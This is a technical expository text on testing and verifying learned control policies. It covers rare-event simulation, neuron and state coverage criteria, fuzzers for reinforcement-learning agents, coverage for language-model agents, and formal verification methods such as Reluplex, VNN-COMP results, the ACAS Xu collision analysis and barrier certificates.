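Engineers can estimate small failure rates with rare-event simulation, which makes dangerous conditions more common and then corrects for the increase. Suppose the drone crashes only when its battery and link fail within the same interval, and the simulator gives each failure an independent chance of 1 in 1,000. A crash then has a probability of 1 in a million. The team raises both chances to 1 in 10, so that 1 simulated flight in 100 ends in a crash. Each failure is now 100 times too common, so the team gives each crash a weight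 of 1/10,000. In 10,000 flights the team sees about 100 crashes with a combined weight of 0.01, and dividing by the number of flights recovers the rate of 1 in a million.

The method saves a lot of computing, but its estimate depends on the frequencies used in the simulator. If cold weather causes both failures, they might coincide once in 10,000 flights, and the true crash rate would then be 100 times the estimate. A hazard the simulator leaves out, such as ice on the rotors, adds nothing to the estimate, however many flights the team runs.

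A related technique splits the path to failure into stages. The simulator copies the runs that reach one stage and continues the copies from there. If one run in ten gets from each stage to the next, and there are six stages, the failure rate is again 1 in a million. This works when failures build up gradually and the team can measure how close a run is to failure. The second drone network's failure doesn't build up gradually, because the network behaves perfectly until both faults occur at once.

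*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) extrapolates from the worst cases observed in testing to those expected in deployment. A language model can answer the same query harmlessly many times and harmfully on occasion, so the paper estimates each test query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. It then fits a curve to the highest probabilities, showing how the maximum grows with the number of queries, and extends the curve to the number expected in deployment. Because the plot is logarithmic, the curve needs only a little more extrapolation to reach billions of queries, which is more than anyone could assemble in a test set.

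The forecast assumes that the test set already reaches the part of the distribution that the curve describes, and that users will send the same kinds of queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both points and suggest checking the fit of each curve and adding uncertainty estimates. Butler and Finelli objected more fundamentally to this kind of extrapolation. They fitted straight lines, also on a logarithmic scale, to the falling failure rates of six programs as programmers removed bugs. Even if the rates kept following these lines, finding the last bug before reaching the target failure rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Nobody could check whether the rates would follow the lines that far, and Butler and Finelli saw little reason to expect a model that is accurate at moderate failure rates to remain accurate at extremely low ones.

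A tester could also search directly for inputs that cause a failure, as the KataGo researchers did. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss real ones if it looks among the wrong kinds of input or gets stuck. Even very rare failures are serious for a Go program if determined opponents can search for them, but the forecast of how often failures would occur naturally is more useful for a drone that nobody is trying to crash.

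Neither the simulator nor the fitted curve would have revealed the problem in CoinRun if the coin had stayed at the right-hand end of every level. Extrapolating from those levels predicts how the policy would do on more levels of the same kind. Jones and colleagues point out that forecasts made during deployment are less vulnerable to changes in the inputs, because forecasters can revise them as real queries arrive, but by then the developer has released the model.

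## What replaces path coverage for a learned policy?

Programmers measure coverage to find out which parts of a program their tests have missed. Failure bounds and forecasts don't provide this information for a policy. A *coverage criterion* defines which parts of a system the tests must exercise, and the coverage figure is the share of those parts that the tests reached. Unlike a hand-written program, a learned policy has no obvious parts to list, so researchers have tried counting neurons, patterns of neurons and regions of the state space.

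### Covering a program that a person wrote

A programmer could write the drone's eight-row table as four lines:

1. Set the action to "inspect".
2. If the wind is high, change it to "hover".
3. If the battery is low or the link is lost, change it to "return".
4. If the battery is low and the wind is high, change it to "land".

*Statement coverage* requires every instruction to run at least once. Here, one test with a low battery and high wind is enough, because the program sets the action to "inspect", then changes it to "hover", "return" and finally "land". This test gives 100 percent statement coverage, but the tester sees only the last of the four actions.

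*Branch coverage* requires every "if" to come out both true and false. A second test in which nothing is wrong achieves this, because all three conditions are then false. The tester has still not seen the drone hover or return.

*Path coverage* requires a test for every possible route through the program. Three "ifs" have eight combinations of true and false, but line 4 can apply only when lines 2 and 3 do, so only five combinations can occur and five tests cover every path. A program with 20 independent "ifs" has over a million paths, and a loop adds more each time it repeats, so full path coverage is rarely practical.

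*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which aviation authorities expect for the most critical flight software, requires the tester to show, for each condition inside an "if", that changing that condition alone changes the outcome of the "if". A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, far fewer than the 2^*n* combinations. For the drone's program, four tests are enough: low battery with high wind, high wind alone, low battery alone, and lost link alone. None of them covers the ordinary state in which the drone should inspect, so all four would still pass if the programmer had typed "hover" in line 1 by mistake.

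Even full path coverage can miss a serious fault. Suppose the programmer forgot about the radio link and wrote line 3 as "If the battery is low, change it to 'return'". A tester can cover all four of this program's paths without cutting the link. The four tests also satisfy MC/DC, and the drone takes the right action in each. But when the link drops in calm air, the drone carries on inspecting. The tests miss this fault because they can only cover code that exists. Someone who read the program alongside the policy table would notice that the program doesn't check the link.

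### One input runs all of a network's code

The drone's network does the same job with almost no branches. Its code runs the same arithmetic for every state, so one test gives full statement coverage, even if the weights are random.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, measured this for fifteen networks that recognised digits and objects, steered cars or detected malicious software. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code for every network, and for most networks a single input was enough. The researchers proposed counting neurons instead. A *neuron* is a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number, and it is active when that number exceeds a threshold *t*. For a set of tests *T* and a set of neurons *N*, neuron coverage is

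NC(*T*, *t*) = (number of neurons in *N* with output above *t* for at least one test in *T*) / (number of neurons in *N*).

By this measure, the same ten inputs covered at most 33.1 percent of any network. They covered between 2.5 and 3.9 percent of each driving network, and at most 1.5 percent of each network that recognised everyday objects.

For the drone, the four scores can serve as the neurons, with a threshold of 0. When the battery is low and the wind is high, the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, all above the threshold, so a single test gives 100 percent neuron coverage. The second manufacturer's network has the same scores in that state and also reaches 100 percent. But the two networks choose different actions when the battery is low and the link is lost in calm air.

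Pei and colleagues used neuron coverage to guide a search for faults. Their tool takes several networks trained for the same task and an input *x* that they all place in class *c*. It then changes *x* step by step to increase

Σ F_k(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ F_j(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ f_n(*x*).

The first term is the confidence of the other networks that *x* belongs to class *c*, the second is the confidence of one chosen network F_j, and the third is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms. If the chosen network disagrees with the rest, at least one of them is probably wrong, so testers can find likely errors without labeling the input. The tool found thousands of disagreements. In one, a driving network correctly turned left in a road scene but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

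There was also some evidence that different kinds of input activate different neurons. In a digit recogniser with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, compared with 45.9 for images of different digits. When the search included the neuron term, it found fewer disagreements, but the altered images differed more from their originals.

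But the percentage depends heavily on how testers set up the count. With a threshold of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the 10,000 images in a standard test set together covered between 57.7 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in each of three networks that recognise digits. With a threshold of 0, and with the layers whose neurons were hardest to activate excluded, the tool reached 100 percent in about seven seconds from nine starting images.

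### Finer measures and what they predict

Later researchers made the criteria more demanding. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for the main variants, most of which use the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data. Surprise coverage, the last one below, appears in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020).

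| Criterion | What tests have to reach | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-multisection coverage | Each of *k* equal sections of a neuron's training range | *k* × number of neurons |
| Boundary coverage | Outputs above and below the training range | 2 × number of neurons |
| Strong activation coverage | An output above the training range | Number of neurons |
| Top-*k* neuron coverage | A place among the *k* most active neurons in a layer | Number of neurons |
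| Top-*k* patterns | A new combination of most active neurons across all layers | Nothing (a plain count) |
| Surprise coverage | Each section of a scale of how unlike the training data an input is | Number of sections |

These figures are useful to an approver only if higher coverage goes with finding more faults or with a more reliable network. As evidence for this, earlier researchers had shown that coverage rose when they added altered, error-provoking images to a test set. But Chen and colleagues noticed that adding any images raises coverage. In their check, 5,000 ordinary images gave *k*-multisection coverage of 58.53 percent. Adding another 5,000 ordinary images raised it to 64.50 percent, while adding 5,000 error-provoking images instead raised it only to 63.83 percent.

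They therefore compared test sets of equal size that mixed ordinary and altered inputs in random proportions, using nine combinations of network and dataset. If the criteria worked, sets with more inputs that caused errors would have higher coverage. For *k*-multisection coverage, the correlation was at least moderate in only 3.45 percent of cases and negative in 44.83 percent. Strong activation coverage did best among the criteria that count neurons, with at least a moderate correlation in 17.24 percent of cases.

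One form of surprise coverage looked much better, with moderate to very strong correlations for five of the nine combinations. But testers must choose an upper limit for surprise to exclude irrelevant inputs. When the researchers lowered this limit in four of the combinations, most of the correlations turned negative.

Coverage also has little correlation with robustness, a network's resistance to small changes in its inputs. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 100 networks, 75 of which they had retrained on altered images. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one standard robustness score (between −0.16 and −0.29) and no significant correlation with another. Retraining with tests that raised coverage did not reliably improve robustness. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because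 retraining, unlike fixing a bug, can in effect produce a new network.

Yang and colleagues tested the value of coverage more directly by retraining a network on images it had got wrong, using either those that raised coverage or those that did not. The resulting networks did not differ significantly on any of eleven quality measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, still lists the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

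This evidence gives an approver no reason to treat high neuron coverage as a sign of safety. However, most of it comes from image recognition and from artificially altered inputs, so it does not prove that neuron coverage is useless for a policy that acts over a whole run.

### Activation patterns as paths

Neuron coverage resembles statement coverage because it records whether each part was ever active but ignores combinations. The closest equivalent of a path is an *activation pattern*, a record of whether each neuron is on or off for a given input. In many networks, a neuron outputs its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A programmer could write each neuron as an "if", and an activation pattern would then be one route through all the "ifs".

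With 268 neurons that can each be on or off, there are 2^268, or about 5 × 10^80, conceivable patterns, but many can't occur. Each first-layer neuron switches on at a flat boundary in the input space, and *n* such boundaries divide a *d*-dimensional space into at most C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*) regions, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. The collision-avoidance system has seven state variables. For a single layer of 300 neurons with seven inputs, the limit is about 41 trillion regions. Testing each region once, at a million tests a second, would take about 16 months, and each further layer can subdivide the regions.

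Testing every activation pattern once would still establish less than path coverage does for the drone's four-line program. In that program, every state on a given path leads to the same action. Within one activation pattern, each action's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the highest-scoring action can change from "return" to "land" as the inputs vary. One test per pattern could miss this change.

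Researchers have also adapted MC/DC to neural networks. Chen and colleagues describe one version that checks whether a sign change in one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. Measuring this took so much computation that they left it out of their main comparison.

### Dividing the state space into cells

Testers can also ignore the network's interior and measure which situations their tests have reached. For *state-grid coverage*, they divide the range of each state variable into bins and count each combination of bins, or cell, as covered when a test run enters it. Reviewers can understand what a cell represents, such as "charge between 20 and 40 percent, wind between 5 and 10 metres per second".

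The bridge drone's grid has eight cells. Its test flights can reach only six of them, so coverage cannot exceed 75 percent however long the team tests. To interpret this figure, a reader needs to know that the other two cells are unreachable under the test conditions, and working that out requires a model of the drone and its surroundings.

For larger systems, the number of cells makes the percentage meaningless. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes each test in the driving simulator CARLA by 66 numbers, including the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. With five bins for each number, the grid has 5^66, or about 10^46, cells. The paper's fastest method ran 2,380 tests in twelve hours. If each had started in a different cell, they would have covered about 2 in every 10^43 cells. The grid includes only starting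 conditions, not the situations that arise during a drive.

Testers can get a usable coverage percentage by choosing two or three variables. Five bins for wind and five for charge make 25 cells, which a team could fill in a week. The team would still miss a fault that depends on ice unless ice happened to be present during one of the flights.

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the grid by estimating how new each state is. One small network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to predict the first one's output for every state the tests reach. The second network predicts well for familiar kinds of state and poorly for new ones, so a large error marks a state worth exploring. The computation this method needs grows only in proportion to the complexity of the environment, but the method can't give a coverage percentage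 because there is no total to divide by.

### Searching for crashes

The curiosity method is part of a *fuzzer*, a program that generates large numbers of tests automatically, usually by making small changes to earlier ones. To test a policy, the fuzzer chooses a starting situation, runs the policy to the end and records whether it crashed. It then bases new tests on the starting situations that led to crashes or that look promising for other reasons.

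In July 2026, Kang and colleagues published a comparison of five fuzzers with random testing, which picks starting situations by chance. The three tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot walks on rough ground, and driving in CARLA. They chose good policies, which failed from 1.1, 1.6 and 7.2 percent of 1,000 random starts, respectively. To exclude impossible starting situations, they counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same start. They gave each method twelve hours and repeated every experiment five times. The table gives the average number of distinct crashes.

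| Method | How it chooses tests | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | By chance | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | Favours starts where small changes affect the reward | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | Looks for failures with different behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | Generates unusual starts with a trained model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | Uses the curiosity method | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
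| SeqDivFuzz | Cuts short runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks and beat CureFuzz on all three. Much of its advantage came from speed. On MountainCar, it ran 626,885 tests, while CureFuzz ran 86,480 and stopped early. Guidance mattered more in CARLA, where random testing fell to fourth place. The CARLA ranking is uncertain, however, because the number of crashes MDPFuzz and QDFuzz found varied between repetitions by more than half the average.

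SeqDivFuzz, which is guided mainly by state coverage, found the fewest crashes on BipedalWalker and CARLA. Its slowness does not fully explain this, because a smaller share of its tests led to distinct crashes than with random testing (1.32 versus 1.81 percent on BipedalWalker, and 3.81 versus 6.61 percent on CARLA). Kang and colleagues think covering more states has only a limited connection with finding crashes. The original MDPFuzz also used a coverage measure, but a later replication found that simpler rules often did better, so the comparison used an updated version.

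A large number of crashes can also come from a few weaknesses. The researchers grouped similar crashes and counted the groups. MDPFuzz found the most crashes in CARLA, but they fell into only 2 groups by behaviour, compared with 6.2 for random testing and 10.4 for G-Model. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from 8 groups of starting situations, more than any other method's, but this wider range of inputs produced only 2 kinds of fall.

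Retraining a policy on the crashes a fuzzer finds can help repair it, but testing the repair with the same fuzzer can be misleading. After the researchers retrained the walking robot on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5 percent fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found 30.7 percent more. A developer who tested only with QDFuzz would have reported a clear improvement. Retraining on SeqDivFuzz's small but varied collection reduced the crashes found by every method by 2.0 to 79.5 percent, so variety may be more useful for repair than for finding crashes.

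### Tests for every version, and hard tests first

Since repair changes the policy, an approver might want tests that remain useful for the next version. Fuzzers don't necessarily provide them, because they look for the weaknesses of one policy. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, used MDPFuzz to find tests that a policy failed in four simple video games, then ran those tests on 20 other strong policies. The other policies failed only 23.5 percent of the time in Breakout. They failed 87.7 percent of the time in Space Invaders, but the researchers could confirm a solution for only 38.3 percent of those tests, and a test that no policy can pass can't be used to judge a policy's quality.

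One method runs each candidate test on a group of policies and scores it by the share that fail, or 0 if they all fail. It then sorts the tests into a two-dimensional grid by how differently the policies behave and how confident they are, and keeps the highest-scoring test in each cell. Tests chosen this way were harder for new policies than tests chosen with a single policy. An approver could keep such a collection and run it on every retrained version. The collection would gradually become less useful if developers trained on it, so the approver would have to keep it secret or replace it.

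*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) uses human knowledge of what makes a task hard to choose tests. Many testing tools use the reward to guide their search for failures, but a well-trained policy may earn the same reward in every successful run, which gives the search no guidance. The paper's method first tries the starts that people expect to be difficult, such as a lander arriving at high speed. An agent can pass a hard task and fail an easier one, so the method also fills the widest gaps between earlier tests. If a team has flown a drone in winds of 0, 1, 3 and 7 metres per second, and the permitted maximum is 10, the next test is at 10, which is 3 away from the nearest earlier test. The one after that is at 5. Compared with random testing, the method cut testing effort by more than half and produced more varied tests. It depends on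 someone knowing what makes the task hard, and few people would have guessed that a ring of stones would defeat KataGo.

### Coverage for language-model agents

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes five coverage figures for agents built on language models: the tools they use, the decision paths they follow, the states they reach, the boundary cases testers try and the underlying models they run on. Tool coverage has a clear denominator because the tools can be listed. If an agent can use ten tools and the tests have called eight, the approver knows which two to ask about. Path coverage is harder to measure, because ten tools already allow 100,000 sequences of five calls. Bhardwaj describes the state space as effectively infinite, since states include natural language, so any percentage for state coverage depends on how the tester groups the states.

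These agents can also respond differently to the same input, so reaching a path once is weak evidence of what usually happens there. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios and complex runs at $5 to $15 each, one check would cost between $25,000 and $75,000. He reports large savings from methods that stop testing once the evidence is sufficient, or that reuse records of earlier runs. But those records cannot contain a path the agent has never taken.

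### What an approver can conclude from a coverage figure

Suppose a safety board has read the drone's four-line program and receives a report of 100 percent branch coverage. The board then knows that every branch it read has run at least once and, if someone checked the outputs, that the program acted correctly in those tests. If the report instead gives 100 percent neuron coverage for a network, the board knows only that every neuron has exceeded some threshold at least once. It hasn't reviewed the neurons and doesn't know how many different behaviours they can produce together, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the policy's behaviour was tested.

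Low coverage is often more informative than high coverage. A tool the tests never called, or a range of wind speeds no flight entered, is a definite gap that the board can ask the developer to fill. A list of such gaps is therefore more useful than the percentage, provided the board can understand and act on the items, unlike "Neuron 212 was never active."

The 3/*n* bound applies only to runs that resemble actual use, so it doesn't cover fuzzing results, because a fuzzer deliberately picks unusual runs. In CARLA, 15.19 percent of MDPFuzz's tests led to a distinct crash, about twice the policy's failure rate from random starts, and neither figure is the rate on real roads. Twelve hours of fuzzing without a crash would show only that one search method found nothing in that time, and would not put an upper limit on failures in use. Kang and colleagues found that different fuzzers produced crashes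 from almost entirely different starting situations, so a board that relied on one fuzzer would probably miss failures that another could find.

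## Can a computer check the branches nobody can read?

If a fuzzer runs for twelve hours without finding a crash, one may still exist. *Formal verification* can sometimes determine whether one does. It uses a computer to prove that a model of the system satisfies a *specification*, a precise statement of a property the controller must have. The proof covers every state within its scope, including states that no test has visited, and nobody has to read the policy.

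### Visiting every reachable state

If a system has few enough states, a program can go through all of them. It begins in the starting state, runs the network to get its action, and uses a model of the environment to find which states may follow and how likely each one is. It repeats this for every new state until none are left. Since the policy fixes the action in each state, only chance determines which state comes next. The result is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them, and software can use it to calculate exactly how likely an event is.

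Suppose that in each interval the bridge drone's battery has a 1 percent chance of running low, and its radio link has a 1 percent chance of dropping. In calm air the wind rises with a probability of 10 percent, and high wind drops with a probability of 20 percent. Let *x* be the probability that the drone eventually lands on the spot if the air is calm now, and *y* the same probability if the wind is high now. Then:

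- *x* = 0.88*x* + 0.1*y*
- *y* = 0.78*y* + 0.2*x* + 0.01

The 0.01 is the chance that the battery runs low in high wind, which makes the drone land. The solution is *x* = 5/32, so about 16 percent of flights that start in calm air end with the drone landing wherever it is. This happens because the drone waits in the wind until its battery runs low, a fault that was hard to see in the eight-row table. The calculation revealed how often this happens only because someone asked how often the drone lands away from its base.

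In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied this method to a network that chooses treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The environment was an existing model built from about 17,000 intensive-care records. Its 717 states are 716 clusters of similar patient conditions and one artificial starting point. The network receives 47 measurements for each cluster and chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

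COOL-MC, the software in the title, first calculated the range of outcomes possible in this model. The probability of survival is 63.3 percent under the worst policy and 87.51 percent under the best, and at least 52.7 percent of patients pass through a state of low blood pressure under any policy. The software then queried the trained network in each state. All 717 states remained reachable, but transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045 because the network had selected one treatment per state. Patients' probability of survival under the network's policy was 87.51 percent, equal to the best possible. This figure has no sampling error, unlike a bound from test runs.

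Despite the perfect score, the network seemed to base the next dose mainly on the last one and much less on the patient's condition. Gross disconnected one measurement at a time from the network and recalculated the survival probability, which dropped most without the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. A second method, which shuffles a measurement's values and records how often the chosen treatment changes, ranked the same measurement first in 93.4 percent of states. Relying on past doses works in the model, where they are correlated with the patient's condition, but Gross warns that it could fail where they aren't.

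Gross also warns against using the results to guide treatment, because the records date from 2001 to 2012 and the clusters leave out clinical detail. But the clusters also made the calculation possible, because dividing each of the 47 measurements into five ranges instead would have produced about 7 × 10^32 combinations.

### Proving a property of the network alone

A computer checking a million states a second could query a network at all 120 million points of the aircraft collision-avoidance table in two minutes, which would take a human reviewer 38 years. But the network also computes an answer for every value between those points, where an aircraft's actual distance and heading usually fall, and this check would miss those answers.

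A proof can cover a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose the drone's link feature *l* now measures the share of radio messages lost, from 0 to 1. The safety board wants to know that the drone always returns to base when its battery is low and the air is calm. In those conditions, the first manufacturer's network scores 3 + 3*l* for returning and 2 + 3*l* for landing, while inspecting and hovering score at most 1. Over the whole range of *l*, returning scores between 3 and 6 and landing between 2 and 5, and because these ranges overlap, they don't prove that returning always scores higher. But if the program splits the range of *l* into four equal parts, the highest score for landing in each part is below the lowest score for returning (2.75 against 3 in the first part). Together, the four results prove the property for every value of *l*.

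The second manufacturer's network scores 2.5 + 4*l* for landing, which is higher than 3 + 3*l* whenever *l* is above 0.5. A verifier would report a counterexample, such as *l* = 1, where landing scores 6.5 against 6. Test flights would reveal this difference between the two networks only if the battery ran low in calm air while more than half of the radio messages were being lost.

Larger networks are harder to check because each neuron can switch on or off. The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose score table Julian and colleagues compressed. A later version uses 45 networks, each for a different combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons, and all 45 together fit in less than 3 MB.

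*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked these networks with a program that searches for an input that would violate the specification. If every neuron is fixed as on or off, the program has only linear equations and inequalities to solve, which is easy. But 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10^90. The program therefore starts with provisional values, some of them inconsistent, and repairs them one neuron at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, only after repairing the same neuron five times. Each split narrows the possible values of other neurons. After splits on about a tenth of the neurons, the rest often had only one possible setting.

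If every case ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property. Otherwise the program produces a specific input that does. The table lists seven of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tried. ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score, and "clear of conflict" means no turn is needed.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
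| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation, one combination of settings: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
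| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| One further test of consistent advice in a particular region | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |

The 35 violations of the second property were acceptable, and the fault was in the specification. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can have the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The violation after "weak left" was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

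Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, by showing how to turn any member of a standard class of hard logic problems into a network. In the worst case, the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network, although many practical networks are much easier to check.

### How far verifiers have come

By 2026, several programs could do in minutes what had taken Reluplex days. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three programs settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. At that limit, the whole set takes at most six hours. A developer who retrains the networks can run all the checks again the same day, whereas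 a count of failure-free test flights would restart from zero.

The competition is also growing, from 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 11 teams and 24 sets in 2026. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of the 3,373 main-track problems. As in the drone example, it calculates bounds on the outputs and splits the problem when they are too loose. Its bounds preserve how each output depends on the inputs, so it could show immediately that 3 + 3*l* always exceeds 2 + 3*l*.

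The largest network had 138 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 properties in that set. But each property covers only changes to the pixels of one particular photograph. A set on control systems had properties covering the entire permitted state space, which is closer to what an approver needs. Three programs settled all 12 problems in this set, but its systems had only two to six state variables. Some image networks of moderate size were still difficult. The winner settled 63 percent of a set that included problems it had previously failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

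An approver who relies on a proof also relies on the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The organisers can expose a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample. On a set of 200 image-recognition problems, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the winner reported proofs for 123. ACT may be right, but the set's designers had removed most of the problems with counterexamples, so the set is a poor test for false proofs. A long-term goal for the competition is to require each program to produce a proof that other software can check.

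Rounding is a further difficulty. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the deployed network rounds at every step, so a property verified by a tiny margin may fail on the actual hardware. Ladner and colleagues use a reproducible rule for such borderline cases, but they acknowledge that the verdict can still depend on how the network is implemented.

### Adding the environment

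None of the ACAS Xu properties in the table guarantees that the aircraft avoid each other. A network may advise a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead, but the turn could come too late, or the next advisory could reverse it. To rule out collisions, a proof has to model the aircraft's motion together with the network's output, from one advisory to the next.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted such a proof by working backwards from a collision. They divided all situations in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart into 1,267,200 small groups. For each group, their program calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, then runs the networks to find which of those positions would have produced an advisory that leads into the group. It repeats this until no earlier position is possible or the aircraft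 are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

To keep the number of positions finite, the program rounds them to a grid before running the networks. Bak and Tran then replayed the paths it found with the original networks and no rounding. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The program still found real collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

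They did get a proof after restricting the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. It covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. At 964.1 feet per second, just below this range, they found another collision. The proof applies to the system with rounding, so a developer relying on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft.

Random simulation found far fewer of these problems. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, an average of 17 ended in a collision when the aircraft flew at the same height. When they started at different heights, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained no collisions. The fastest aircraft to collide in 150 million such encounters was flying at 343 feet per second, compared with the 964.1 that the backward search found.

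Other methods work forwards. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a typical procedure, in which a program starts with a set containing every permitted starting state. The program calculates a set that is certain to contain every state the machine could reach before its next decision, and checks whether this set overlaps the unsafe states. It then bounds the network's outputs over the set to find which commands are possible, and repeats the process for each command. If it finds no overlap within the chosen number of decisions, the machine is safe for that long.

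The sets have to be slightly too large, because the program cannot calculate their exact shape, and the excess can build up. If each step adds 10 percent, an uncertainty of 1 metre becomes 117 metres after 50 steps, even if the real drone never drifts that far. The program then has to return "unknown", as *ReachNN* (2019) reports for runs in which the sets "start to blow up".

### A certificate for flights of any length

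Another way to avoid following the sets forward is to find a *barrier certificate*, a formula that gives each state a number *B* and keeps safe runs apart from unsafe states. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, give the conditions. In the simplest version, there must be three numbers γ ≤ δ < η such that:

- *B* is at most γ in every starting state.
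- *B* is at least η in every unsafe state.
- If *B* is at most δ now, it is still at most δ after the next step, whatever disturbance occurs.

A run that starts below δ can then never get above it, so it can never reach an unsafe state. The program only has to check single steps, but the conclusion holds for a run of any length.

For the drone, let *B* be the charge needed to fly home minus the charge remaining, in percentage points. With a full battery at its base, *B* is −100. The drone is in danger of not getting home when *B* reaches 0. Suppose an interval of inspecting or hovering raises *B* by at most 4, and an interval of flying home leaves it unchanged because the distance shrinks as the battery drains. The policy sends the drone home whenever *B* is above −5. If *B* is −5 or less, one more interval raises it to −1 at most. If *B* is between −5 and −1, the drone flies home and *B*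 stays the same. With γ = −100, δ = −1 and η = 0, all three conditions hold, so the drone always gets home with at least 1 percent charge left.

Few real systems have such an obvious formula, so researchers often train a second network to calculate *B*. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) describes a training loop that uses verifiers such as α,β-CROWN. The verifier searches for a state that breaks one of the conditions, the developers train on that state, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds no more. Nobody has to read the second network either, because the verifier checks the conditions directly.

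How large a system this method can handle depends heavily on the system's structure. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports certificates with full guarantees for systems subject to random disturbances, but only up to five dimensions. Alavi and colleagues certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. They considered only *monotone* systems, in which higher values now never lead to lower values later. In a monotone traffic network, for example, adding cars now never leaves any road with fewer cars later, so a program can check the extreme corners of a range of traffic conditions and skip everything in between. With suitable divisions of the state space, the number of simulator queries grows in proportion to the number of variables, whereas it typically grows exponentially for methods that treat the system as a black box.

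Their method also requires that an unsafe state stay unsafe when it becomes "higher", as with congestion, and it doesn't always find a certificate. Many systems aren't monotone, because an increase in one variable lowers another. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can form part of a larger monotone one, so the method may apply beyond their examples.

### What a proof takes for granted

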